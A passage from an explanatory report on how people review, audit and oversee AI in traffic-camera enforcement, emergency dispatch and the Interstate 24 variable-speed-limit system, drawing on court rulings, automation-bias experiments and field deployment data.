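The drivers also wanted to know how the software had reached its result, and the court ordered Uber to tell the three of them which factors the software had taken into account and roughly how much each one weighed. It rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything, but limited the right to this information to solely automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises that limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person takes the final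 decision. He prefers the view of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such information about a decision that was not fully automated.

Under this limit, a driver who contests a camera fine can use this right to demand an explanation of the software only if the human review was a formality. If the review was genuine, the driver has to rely on the evidence that the court or agency discloses under its own rules, even though the software may have been the only reason anyone looked at the photograph.

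Drivers who won the right to an explanation did not get one quickly. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied in the case of two drivers and owed them €584,000 in penalties, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. ADCU, a partisan source because it is the union that supported the drivers, also reports that Uber had responded to the order with more information about its human review and none about the profiling.

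A much larger penalty may have followed. *Uber Fined €825 Million for Automated Driver Account Suspensions Without Due Process* (OECD, 2026) reports that the Dutch data protection authority fined the company over suspensions between 2020 and 2022. This is weak evidence by itself, because it is an AI-generated entry in an incident database and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

### Why German courts trust a speed reading

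A reviewer can confirm less from a photograph in a speeding case than in a case about holding a phone. A speeding car looks much like one at the legal limit, so even a careful reviewer can confirm only the number plate and the driver, not the speed, which the device calculates.

In the 1990s, Germany's Federal Court of Justice developed a rule for speed evidence from a "standardised measurement procedure", meaning one whose conditions of use and steps are fixed so that the same circumstances should produce the same result. When the police use such a procedure, the trial judge needs to state only which one it was and how much they deducted for measurement tolerance, usually 3 km/h for speeds up to 100 km/h and 3% above that. The judge has to investigate further only if there are concrete signs of a measurement error in that case.

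The rule depends on type approval, in which an official body tests a model of device before the police may use it. German law has called this process conformity assessment since 2015, but the idea is much the same. The Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), the national metrology institute, examines the model's design and software, and the verification authorities then check individual devices at regular intervals. The police must also set up and operate each device according to its manual.

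This saves judges from needing an expert witness for every contested speeding fine. But to make the judge look more closely, the driver has to point to a concrete sign of error, and the best place to find one may be in data that the driver has never seen.

### Three rulings on raw measurement data

Some devices do not keep all their raw measurement data. In July 2019 the Constitutional Court of the German state of Saarland heard a complaint from a driver convicted on a reading from one of them, the TraffiStar S350. Its manufacturer, Jenoptik, also checks phone and seatbelt images in Victoria.

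The court found that the conviction violated the driver's rights to a fair trial and an effective defence. It accepted that judges may rely on standardised procedures, but only if the defendant has a real chance to check the result for errors. Without the raw measurement data, the driver's expert could not test the reading, and the court saw no compelling reason why the device could not store the data. The ruling rests on Saarland's constitution and binds only that state. Higher regional courts elsewhere in Germany declined to follow it.

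A driver in Bavaria asked for data about his measurement that existed but were not in the case file. The authority and the lower courts refused, essentially because the procedure was standardised and he had not shown any sign of error. In November 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court held that this refusal violated his right to a fair trial, and that a defendant may look for errors in existing data without first proving that there are any.

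That right covers only information that has a connection with the alleged offence and some possible relevance to the defence, and the driver has to ask for it in good time. The judges also left the standardised procedure in place. If the driver's expert finds nothing, the trial judge can still convict on the reading.

The decision did not settle what happens if the data do not exist. In June 2023 the same court declined to hear a complaint from a driver who argued that a fair trial requires the authorities to use devices that store raw data. The judges found the complaint inadmissible because the driver had not adequately explained how the constitution would create such a duty. They did not rule that no duty exists, but drivers outside Saarland still have none they can rely on.

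The two federal decisions give authorities an incentive to use devices that delete their readings. An authority whose device stores the readings must give them to a driver who makes a proper request, and may then face an expert's report, while an authority whose device deletes them has nothing to hand over. Legislators or the PTB could remove this incentive by making storage a condition of approval.

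### Whether stored data would reveal an error

The PTB has argued that approved devices do not need to store raw data for later checks. During approval, the institute compares a device with more accurate reference equipment under varied traffic conditions. An expert who recalculates a speed years later has only the device's own readings, so if the sensor measured every distance wrongly, the recalculation would repeat the error. The device's software is also supposed to discard a measurement when its readings are inconsistent.

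In an invented example of what raw data can add, a laser device measures the distance to an approaching car four times, a tenth of a second apart.

| Time | Car at a steady speed | Last reading from another part of the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 50.0 m | 50.0 m |
| 0.1 s | 48.3 m | 48.3 m |
| 0.2 s | 46.6 m | 46.6 m |
| 0.3 s | 44.9 m | 43.7 m |

In the middle column, the car covers 5.1 metres in 0.3 seconds, which is 17 metres per second, or about 61 km/h. In the right-hand column, the last laser pulse bounced off a part of the car that is 1.2 metres nearer. A device that used only the first and last readings would calculate 6.3 metres in 0.3 seconds, or about 76 km/h. With a limit of 50 km/h and the usual deduction, that reading would put the driver about 23 km/h over the limit instead of 8.

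An expert with all four readings would notice that the car appeared to move 1.7 metres, 1.7 metres and then 2.9 metres, and that no ordinary car can speed up that much in a tenth of a second. The final speed alone would not reveal the problem. A real device takes many more readings and should reject such a series, as the PTB would point out. The disagreement is about whether a driver has to trust that the device did so.

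Type approval shows that a model measures accurately under the test conditions, but it cannot rule out errors under a rare combination of circumstances that nobody tested. Such errors occurred with the Leivtec XV3, an approved speed camera. In 2021 its manufacturer asked the authorities to stop using it after outside experts produced wrong readings in their own tests. This weakens the argument that approval makes later checks unnecessary. It does not prove that stored data would have exposed the fault sooner, because the experts compared the device with a reference, as the PTB recommends.

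The PTB is probably right that recalculation cannot confirm a speed independently, and the Saarland judges are right that it can reveal some faulty readings. There is a good case for storing the data even if errors are rare, because a few hundred readings of time and distance take up far less space than the photograph that the authority already keeps.

For a camera that detects phones, the photograph serves much the same purpose as raw measurement data. A driver, a lawyer and a judge can all look at it and disagree with the software without knowing how the software works. But this is true only if the agency keeps the original photograph. A cropped or heavily compressed copy may no longer show whether the dark shape in a driver's hand has a screen, and software that sharpens an image can add detail the camera never recorded.

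A German-style presumption of accuracy would also be harder to justify for such a camera. The software might meet the literal test of a standardised procedure, because a fixed version gives the same answer for the same image. But it can be consistently wrong about drivers who hold a wallet, and a court can't allow for this by deducting a tolerance, as it can deduct 3 km/h from a speed reading. The court can avoid the problem by deciding from the photograph itself and giving the flag no weight as evidence.

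## Experiments with people who check or act on AI output

A court can establish that a reviewer had the photograph and the authority to reject it. Measuring how often reviewers in that position still make mistakes takes experiments, because the researchers know the right answer. Most of the relevant experiments come from emergency dispatch, medical screening and baggage security, so applying their results to traffic cameras requires some care.

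### The Copenhagen trial

A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can talk the caller through chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested whether software could help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests sooner and more often. Their model analysed calls to Copenhagen's emergency medical service between September 2018 and December 2019. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from the conversation so far and generated an alert when the probability passed a set threshold.

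A random number generator assigned 5,242 of the flagged calls to one of two groups. In one group, the alert appeared prominently on the dispatcher's main screen, and the dispatcher could follow or ignore it. In the other, the system recorded the alert but did not show it. The researchers then used a national registry to identify the patients who had had a cardiac arrest. After they excluded the false alerts and some other calls, such as those in which someone had already started resuscitation, 654 calls remained.

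Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = .15). A rough calculation from these counts suggests that the alert's true effect could be anything from a slight drop in recognition to a rise of about 7 percentage points. Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups, and dispatchers were not significantly more likely to give resuscitation instructions when they saw the alert.

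The model did better on its own. It processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests recognised | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Suspected cardiac arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

In the group that saw alerts, the model also produced its result about 20 seconds before the dispatcher reached a conclusion. Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not act on the alerts, and say they should have given the dispatchers more training. One possible reason, shown in the last row of the table, is that more than four in five alerts were false, so a dispatcher who had learned from experience would have been right to doubt the next one. Following every alert would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. The tool also gave no reason for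 its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so the dispatcher could not tell a well-founded alert from a poor one.

The trial's design is another part of the explanation. It compared only calls that the model had flagged, and these seem to have been easier, because dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without help, against 77.5% of all cardiac arrests. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have improved the result by only 9.5 points. Dispatchers may also have learned from the alerts they saw and applied what they learned to calls where the alert was hidden, which would have narrowed the gap further.

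The trial therefore measured only dispatchers' failure to act on correct alerts, which is the opposite of automation bias. It does not show how often dispatchers followed wrong advice, because the researchers excluded false alerts from the main comparison. It also does not show whether they listened less carefully when no alert appeared, because calls without an alert were not part of the trial.

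### What dispatch studies have found since

The Copenhagen model is now old, but few later studies have tested what dispatchers do with a newer one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) searched for research published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18 studies. Only the Copenhagen study and a Swedish one published in March 2026 were randomised trials.

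The Swedish trial dealt with a different decision, in which a dispatcher has to choose which of several waiting patients gets the next free ambulance. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 such situations at two centres, all involving adults to whom a nurse had already given a low priority. The dispatcher pressed a button to compare the patients. In about half of the situations, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk. The dispatcher made the final choice after talking to the nurses who had taken the calls.

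A choice counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs, as measured by the crew on arrival, or if the patients tied. Dispatchers chose correctly 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have been correct 55.7% of the time, so the decision was hard with or without the tool.

This time the advice changed dispatchers' choices. Those who could see the tool's choice picked the same patient 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for those who could not. Spangler and colleagues estimate that always following the tool would have raised the share of correct choices to 72.2%. Since dispatchers overrode the tool in 19.1% of cases, their choices in those cases must have been right about 20 percentage points less often than the tool's. Some of these overrides may have been sensible for reasons that vital signs do not capture, such as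 severe pain.

The screen also showed the model's confidence, in red for high and orange for low. The model was right 78.5% of the time when its confidence was high and 67.4% when it was low, but dispatchers followed it almost equally often in both cases (81.7% and 80.3%). Adding a confidence score to camera flags may therefore not make reviewers check low-confidence images more carefully.

The main result is fragile. The difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 situations because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. They had to estimate some missing vital signs using random numbers, and they report that changing those numbers can change whether the result is significant. Some dispatchers also seem to have repeated the comparison when the tool's advice did not appear. Lee and colleagues rate the Swedish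 trial as having a high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns".

If the Swedish effect is real, the advice may have worked better than Copenhagen's because of its form. The Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation and prompted the dispatcher to send extra vehicles, which usually weren't needed. The Swedish dispatcher had asked for the comparison and had to send the ambulance to someone anyway, so following the advice required no extra ambulance.

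Most of the other research did not involve dispatchers. Eleven of the studies that Lee and colleagues found developed a model and tested it on past records, but none checked it on independent data from elsewhere. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian study, has the same limitation. Its model used call recordings and patients' medical histories, and it recognised 81.0% of strokes and correctly ruled out 79.6% of other calls. It also caught 9 of 14 strokes that the emergency centre had missed.

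The centre handles about 56,000 calls a year, so a model that wrongly flags a fifth of the calls without a stroke would produce roughly 11,000 false alerts a year to find a few hundred strokes. Iversen and colleagues have not yet tuned the threshold and present the work as exploratory. But seeing the alerts did not significantly change how many cardiac arrests the Copenhagen dispatchers recognised, even though their ratio of true to false alerts was far more favourable.

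### Following advice that is wrong

In the dispatch trials, people ignored good advice. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether people would follow bad advice. In their online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 other people each read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants decided whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

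The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants had no AI advice. The others saw advice from a language model that either treated the men alike regardless of race or religion, or had been deliberately trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("you should call for police help") or only a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

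Participants showed no significant bias without advice. When given biased recommendations, both clinicians and non-experts called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, with odds ratios between 1.49 and 1.72. An odds ratio of 1.5 would raise a 40% chance of a police call to 50%.

When the same biased model only flagged a risk of violence, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. However, the unbiased model's flags also had less influence than its recommendations. Clinicians gave the flags some weight, but non-experts did not follow them to any significant degree.

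The result is relevant to wrong approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a flag that should have been rejected. The experiment resembles camera review in one important way, since participants could see the evidence and could have reached their own conclusion. The task was otherwise quite different, because they read text instead of looking at photographs, decided eight cases instead of hundreds, and knew that nobody would come to harm. The summaries also stated race and religion openly, which may have made participants more cautious and hidden a bias that a face or a name would have triggered.

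### How a long run of similar images changes a reviewer's threshold

Camera reviewers can wrongly approve a fine for an innocent driver or wrongly reject one for an offender. Psychologists distinguish between two causes of such mistakes, which are how well a person can tell images that show an offence from those that don't, and how much evidence they want before they call something an offence (their threshold).

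Suppose the reviewer scores each image by how much the object in the driver's hand looks like a phone. On an invented scale, scores average 0 for images without a phone and 2 for images with one, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The reviewer approves every image that scores above a threshold.

| Threshold | Offenders wrongly rejected | Innocent drivers wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
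| 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 7% |

The reviewer's eyesight and skill are the same in all three rows. If only 20 of 1,000 images show a phone, a threshold of 1.0 leads to about 156 wrong approvals and 3 wrong rejections. Raising it to 1.5 leads to about 65 wrong approvals and 6 wrong rejections. Total errors fall by more than half, so a reviewer who has seen hundreds of images without a phone has a good reason to demand more evidence, although they then miss twice as many offenders.

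This shift appears consistently in experiments. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched for a target when it appeared in 1% to 30% of images (usually 2% to 5%) and when it appeared in about half. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to recognise targets did not change reliably. In some experiments, people missed 30% to 40% of rare targets, compared with 10% of common ones. Radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because researchers published striking results more readily, so the average effect could be too high.

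People who rarely find anything may also miss things because they stop searching sooner or press the "nothing here" key automatically. An undo button can let them correct the automatic presses, but Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that letting people correct their answers did not remove the effect in harder searches.

These experiments are relevant to wrong rejections, and most directly to an auditor who samples images that the software did not flag. Perhaps one in 500 of those images shows an offence. The auditor could easily miss several of the offences in the sample and so underestimate how many the software misses.

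A reviewer of flagged images may be in the reverse situation. If 90% of flags are correct, innocent drivers are rare, and the threshold should drift downwards. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, people need less evidence to report a target when targets are common. With 1,000 flagged images, 100 of them showing innocent drivers, a drop in the threshold from 1.0 to 0.5 would raise wrong fines from about 16 to 31.

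The evidence for this second effect is weaker. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* reports that people missed targets more often when they were rare, but did not raise more false alarms when targets were common. Participants made only a few false alarms per session, so a modest difference might not have shown up. Caruso and colleagues compared rare targets with targets in about half the images, so their analysis does not cover a queue in which nine in ten flags are right.

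Feedback also complicates the prediction. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because this reminded them how rare the targets were. They cite an experiment by Song and Wolfe on detecting road hazards, the closest of these experiments to traffic. People in that experiment became more cautious about rare hazards only when they received feedback.

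Camera reviewers may not learn whether they were right unless a driver contests the fine. They also search less than radiologists do, because they know roughly where a driver's hands will be, and spend more of their effort deciding what an ambiguous object is. In classification experiments without feedback, people sometimes widened a category as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who saw fewer and fewer phones might similarly begin to count wallets as phones. An agency therefore cannot tell from laboratory experiments which way its reviewers have drifted, and has to test them.

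### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Many governments nevertheless treat human review as a sufficient safeguard. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes it as the default safeguard in current US policy on government AI. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) makes the best-developed case against relying on it.

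Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In his view, the policies then let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for harm, because a person was supposed to prevent it. He also told the Financial Times that overseers often have tight schedules and many cases to get through (quoted by the University of Michigan's Ford School, 2025).

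The experiments give his first claim considerable support. People followed biased recommendations, did not respond to many correct alerts and mostly ignored a confidence signal that would have helped them. His second claim is about institutions, so laboratory experiments cannot confirm it, but it could easily apply to cameras. If a technician has sworn to a certificate for every fine, an agency can blame a run of wrong fines on careless technicians, even if it gave them ten seconds per image and software that wrongly flagged every wallet.

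An imperfect reviewer can still be worth having if the agency designs the task well and measures the results. If software wrongly flags 70 drivers and the reviewer catches half of these errors, the review prevents 35 wrong fines. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who used the tool did better than those without it, even though their overrides seem to have reduced accuracy somewhat. In the crisis-hotline experiment, a change of wording removed the measured effect of a biased model.

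This reply answers the claim that review is useless, but it does not defend a law that merely requires someone to look. It comes close to Green's own proposal, which would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm and show empirical evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification democratically before the agency could adopt the system. Defenders of human review could accept the demand for evidence and still doubt that every new camera model needs public approval.

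Measurement also depends on knowing the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that it is hard to prove software swayed an overseer when people dispute what the unbiased answer is, as with fairness in hiring. It concludes that expert testimony seems to be the only workable proof for now. The right answer is easier to establish for camera enforcement, because an agency can photograph volunteers holding phones, wallets and medical devices and know what each image shows. A dispatch centre can compare its decisions with hospital diagnoses, though only for patients who reach a hospital.

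### Remedies that researchers have tested

Independent double review, which Victoria's contractor already uses, reduces errors only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves fines for 10% of innocent drivers, and a team leader with the same error rate settles disagreements. Together they will fine 2.8% of innocent drivers if their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% if all three misjudge the same images.

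Chen and Howe describe earlier work by Wolfe and colleagues in which a second searcher did little to reduce missed targets, because when one person missed a target, the other usually did too. Those misses were wrong rejections, so the result does not show how many wrong approvals a second reviewer would catch. But two reviewers are both likely to mistake a black wallet held to the ear for a phone. An agency could check this from its log by counting how often its two reviewers disagree and how often both approve an image that a court or appeal later rejects.

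Hiding the AI's verdict should protect reviewers from wrong advice. The crisis-hotline experiment offers some support, because participants without AI advice showed no significant bias. But the Swedish dispatchers who could not see the tool's choice made worse decisions than those who could. Hiding the verdict makes most sense when the reviewer can judge the available evidence at least as well as the software. This is plausible for a clear photograph of a driver's hand, but much less so for a choice between two patients on the phone.

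Hiding the software's verdict is also difficult, because if only flagged images reach the queue, reviewers know what the software concluded about each one. The agency would have to mix in unflagged images, which would add work and show reviewers more innocent drivers. A simpler step is to remove the label and confidence score and ask reviewers what the driver is holding before asking whether to approve. The hotline experiment suggests that such framing could matter, but it did not test this version.

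Test images with known answers can serve two purposes, and the evidence differs for each. Chen and Howe tried to use them for one of these, making people more alert. In two experiments, each with 34 participants, mostly students, people searched noisy pictures for a letter or a blurred disc that appeared in 4% of them. In one arrangement, two people searched each picture independently and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each picture, but the researchers added enough pictures with a target to raise the share containing one to 44%. They told participants afterwards whether they had found the targets in the added pictures. Other participants then checked the targets reported in the ordinary pictures.

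The extra targets made people more willing to report a target. In the more realistic experiment, participants found more targets, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants became no better at telling targets from other shapes. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Their warning applies even more strongly to a camera programme, where a false alarm would be a wrong fine. Filling the review queue with test images of obvious phone use could make reviewers more inclined to fine innocent drivers. Adding images of innocent drivers should have the opposite effect and let more offenders go, although Chen and Howe did not test that.

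A shorter version has had mixed results. Wolfe and colleagues inserted ten bursts of 40 images into a long search for rare items in luggage. Half the images in each burst contained targets, and people received feedback on all of them. People then missed fewer rare targets but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this was the only one of seven remedies tried that improved detection. According to Chen and Howe, later studies with cytologists and airport screeners found that the bursts also improved people's ability to tell targets from other items. They add that the effect wears off within a few dozen images, so an agency would have to repeat the bursts often.

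Using test images only to measure reviewers is safer. It does not need to improve anyone's performance, and the test images can be a small share of the queue, which should leave the threshold nearly unchanged. If a reviewer approves 10 of 200 images known to be innocent, their rate of wrong approvals is probably between 2% and 8%. A weekly summary of their results may be better than correcting reviewers after each image. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift with feedback after every image than with no feedback, but no reliable difference between summaries after a block of images and no feedback. The evidence on summaries comes from a single publication.

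Limits on how fast people may work have the least direct evidence. A forced delay stops people from pressing the wrong key out of habit in easy searches, but Wolfe and colleagues found that making people search for longer in difficult ones did not reduce misses. A rule that every image must stay open for ten seconds could therefore produce a tidy log without changing the decisions. Fast decisions are also not necessarily careless. The Swedish dispatchers took a median of 96 seconds to send the ambulance with the tool and 202 seconds without it, and their choices with the tool were no worse.

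These experiments did not test a limit on images per shift, which is meant to prevent fatigue and pressure and is different from a minimum time per image. They therefore do not show that workload is harmless. Until someone tests such a limit, an agency has reason to set one cautiously and compare its reviewers' errors early and late in the shift.

### Testing real camera reviewers

The Copenhagen and Swedish trials involved working dispatchers, so they are direct evidence about emergency calls. None of the experiments described here used people who review traffic-camera images for violations. The professionals with the most similar work were the radiologists and security officers in the visual-search studies, but they look for different things in different kinds of images.

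An agency could fill this gap fairly cheaply by mixing staged photographs into its reviewers' ordinary work, randomly showing or hiding the software's label, and counting both kinds of error. To detect a fall in wrong approvals from 10% to 5%, it would need about 430 judgements of innocent drivers under each condition, or a total of 43 from each of 20 reviewers. The real number would be somewhat higher, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. No driver would risk a wrong fine in the test, provided the agency removed the staged images before issuing notices.

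## AI control of signals and speed limits in the field

In the experiments with reviewers, the researchers knew the right answers, but on a working road there are no known answers to check the AI's decisions against. Most of the evidence about traffic AI in daily use comes from the agencies and companies that run it. People's roles differ widely between these systems. Near Nashville, software posts motorway speed limits without waiting for approval. In Boston and Seattle, engineers approve every change that Google's software recommends. In San José, software can request a green light whenever a bus approaches.

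### Speed limits on Interstate 24

The most detailed public account of AI control on a real road concerns 17 miles of Interstate 24 in Tennessee, where overhead signs show variable speed limits. The limits drop ahead of a queue so that drivers slow down before they reach it. On 8 March 2024 the state switched the signs to a policy that a team led by Vanderbilt University had trained by reinforcement learning. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the first field deployment of its kind. The team's later paper, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), gives a fuller account that covers the first six months.

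The system has 67 controllers, 34 westbound and 33 eastbound, about half a mile apart. Every 30 seconds, each one chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph based on the speed and density of traffic at two nearby radar sensors and the limit the next controller down the road has just chosen. All 67 use the same policy. Training penalized the policy for posting high limits in congestion and rewarded it for stepping limits down smoothly towards a queue and for posting high limits when the road was clear.

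The team trained the policy in a simulator, with eight controllers on seven miles of road, and then tested it on a simulated version of the westbound road. They then ran it on live radar data for several weeks, without connecting it to the signs, before letting it control traffic. Each new release still goes through about a month of testing on live data and then an acceptance test with the state's own software. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process. The language-model signal controller with a safety filter, by comparison, is a research proposal.

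Nobody approves individual speed limits. The 67 controllers each choose a limit every 30 seconds, making about 193,000 decisions a day. The state's traffic management software checks each limit against the operating rules and posts it. Operators watch the road, record incidents and can lower the maximum limit on a stretch, for example during roadworks. They are therefore on the loop, as they are at an adaptive junction.

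The log records measured speeds and posted limits every 30 seconds. The team has also published the control software and a recording of one morning peak, with the inputs and outputs of each step, so an outside engineer can rerun that morning and check that the software produces the same limits. Few agencies offer outsiders anything similar, and it is a good model for a city that wants its vendor's decisions to be reproducible.

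### Rules that mask or correct a choice

The first rule applies before the policy chooses. US standards allow a drop of no more than 10 mph between successive signs that warn of slowing traffic. The software works backwards from the far end of the road and removes any option that would break this rule, so the policy cannot select that option even if it scores highest. This technique is called invalid action masking. If one sign shows 30 mph, the sign before it can show only 30 or 40, and if that one shows 40, the sign before it can show at most 50.

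Three further rules, which Zhang and colleagues call safety guards, correct the choice afterwards.

| Guard | Policy's choice | What drivers see |
|---|---|---|
| Speed matching | 30 mph where traffic is moving at 47 mph | 50 mph, if the next sign shows at least 40 |
| Maximum limit | 70 mph where the maximum is 55 mph | 55 mph |
| No bounce at a single sign | 30, 60 and 50 mph on three successive signs | 30, 50 and 50 mph |

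The traffic management centre asked for speed matching because it wanted limits that staff could easily explain to drivers, but the rule prevents the policy from trying less obvious ways of breaking up a traffic jam. The guard acts only when the policy sets a limit of 30 mph, or sets 70 mph on a crowded road, so it would not correct a limit of 40 mph where traffic was moving freely at 65 mph.

### What the 98% figure counts

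Zhang and colleagues report that the policy controlled the signs up to 98% of the time without a guard intervening. They analysed 34 million decisions, but that total mostly reflects how often the signs update, and many decisions presumably repeated the previous limit. The 98% figure excludes signs with a maximum below 70 mph.

| Share of decisions that no guard changed | Whole day | Peak hour |
|---|---|---|
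| Westbound, all signs | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Eastbound, all signs | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Westbound, only signs with a 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound, only signs with a 70 mph maximum | 97.6% | 86.5% |

There is a reasonable case for leaving out those signs. The policy was trained on a road where every controller could post 70 mph, so it keeps selecting 70 at signs that may show only 55 or 65, and a guard lowers the limit each time. These corrections are a nuisance, but they are predictable and don't indicate danger. But the peak-hour figures matter more than the daily average, because the right limit at quiet times is usually 70 mph and there is little to correct. In the eastbound peak, guards changed about one decision in seven even at the ordinary signs, mostly to bring the limit closer to the speed of traffic.

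The 98% also includes decisions in which the mask overrode the policy's first choice. If the policy ranked an unlawful drop from 70 to 30 mph highest and the mask forced a different choice, that decision still counts toward the 98%. Counting these overrides separately would show how well the policy had learned the 10 mph rule.

The figure shows that a policy trained in a simulator seldom breaks the operating rules on a real road. A sudden fall in the figure after a software update would also give engineers a reason to investigate. However, it is weak evidence of safety because the guards do not check whether a limit was right for the drivers who saw it. The speed-matching guard relies on the same radar as the policy, and the software estimates missing readings from the others. If a queue forms between two sensors that both detect free-flowing traffic, a limit of 70 mph can pass every rule.

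### Missed warnings

Zhang and colleagues had a better test, because 276 cameras track individual vehicles on about four miles of the same road. They reconstructed the journeys of virtual drivers through traffic recorded on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Whenever a virtual driver slowed below 30 mph between two signs, the sign the driver had just passed should have shown 30 mph.

The AI system gave that warning 88.6% of the time. The rule-based system it replaced, which the team ran in the background on the same radar data, would have given it 74.4% of the time. False warnings stayed at about 1.6% of all warnings, so the improvement did not come from posting 30 mph more freely. But the AI still missed more than one warning in ten. In the researchers' example of a missed warning, a driver passes a sign showing 50 mph and then meets traffic moving at less than 10 mph.

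When the team judged the AI with the radar readings that control it, the success rate appeared to be 98.0%. The cameras brought that down by more than nine points. An agency that audits a system using only the system's own sensors can therefore get a flattering result, because the audit misses the same queues. (The radar data also made false warnings look more common than they were, at 8.0%.)

Some of the missed warnings came from the inputs rather than the policy. In a further test, the success rate rose to 94.0% when the researchers replaced the radar data with camera data and left the policy unchanged. An investigator who had only a log of the posted limits could not tell whether to retrain the policy or buy better sensors.

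### Whether crashes fell

The variable limits began in June 2023, and the team compared crashes in the year before with crashes in the year after. They counted a sign as active when it showed a limit below its maximum. Crashes near active signs fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, while crashes near inactive signs rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5. The combined total was 42.0 crashes a month before and 42.3 after.

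That flat total may still be an achievement, because traffic on the road grew by 6.6% and crashes on two nearby motorways rose by roughly 9% and 19%. But it does not support the 26% reduction in the paper's abstract, which seems to come from adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. The full title of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI system with the 14% reduction in crashes on the corridor.

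The reinforcement-learning policy had little time to affect either figure because it controlled the signs for only the last three and a half months of the "after" year. Rule-based software ran them before that. Some of the confusion comes from the state calling the whole package an AI-based decision support system, even for the months when it followed fixed rules.

Chance could also easily explain the main result, which is that crashes near active signs fell from about 221 to 190 over a year. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month, and that is harder to attribute to chance. But the state introduced the variable speed limits together with signs that close individual lanes, so the limits may account for only part of the drop.

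The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) explains that the department ruled out switching the system off for a comparison because it did not want to deprive the public of the system's benefits. The department could instead have alternated the old rules and the new policy from week to week. This would have kept variable limits in place throughout and let the evaluators separate the effect of the AI from that of the signs.

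### Operators whom the software is meant to persuade

The software's speed limits need no approval, but it can also recommend actions to staff, such as changing signal timings on a parallel road when a crash diverts traffic. The Tennessee Department of Transportation wanted the software to work out what the operator should do and then "get the operator to do it". The department's goals included low percentages of recommendations modified and ignored, which it planned to measure through surveys and interviews.

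Those goals are understandable for a department that has paid for advice and wants people to use it, but they are poor measures of oversight because an operator with severe automation bias would get a perfect score. A better measure would count how often operators rejected bad recommendations and how often they rejected good ones. The evaluation was also not fully independent, because the engineering firm Stantec led both the project's management and its evaluation.

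Some evidence suggests that operators respond to what the software does. On average, the AI lowered the limits less than a minute after an unexpected queue began, while operators took more than nine minutes to log the incident. Some operators now treat an unusual drop in the speed limits as a sign of a crash and check the nearby cameras, which probably gets help to drivers sooner. But operators who come to rely on these drops may look less carefully at stretches where the limits have not changed, and any queue the AI missed would be on one of those stretches.

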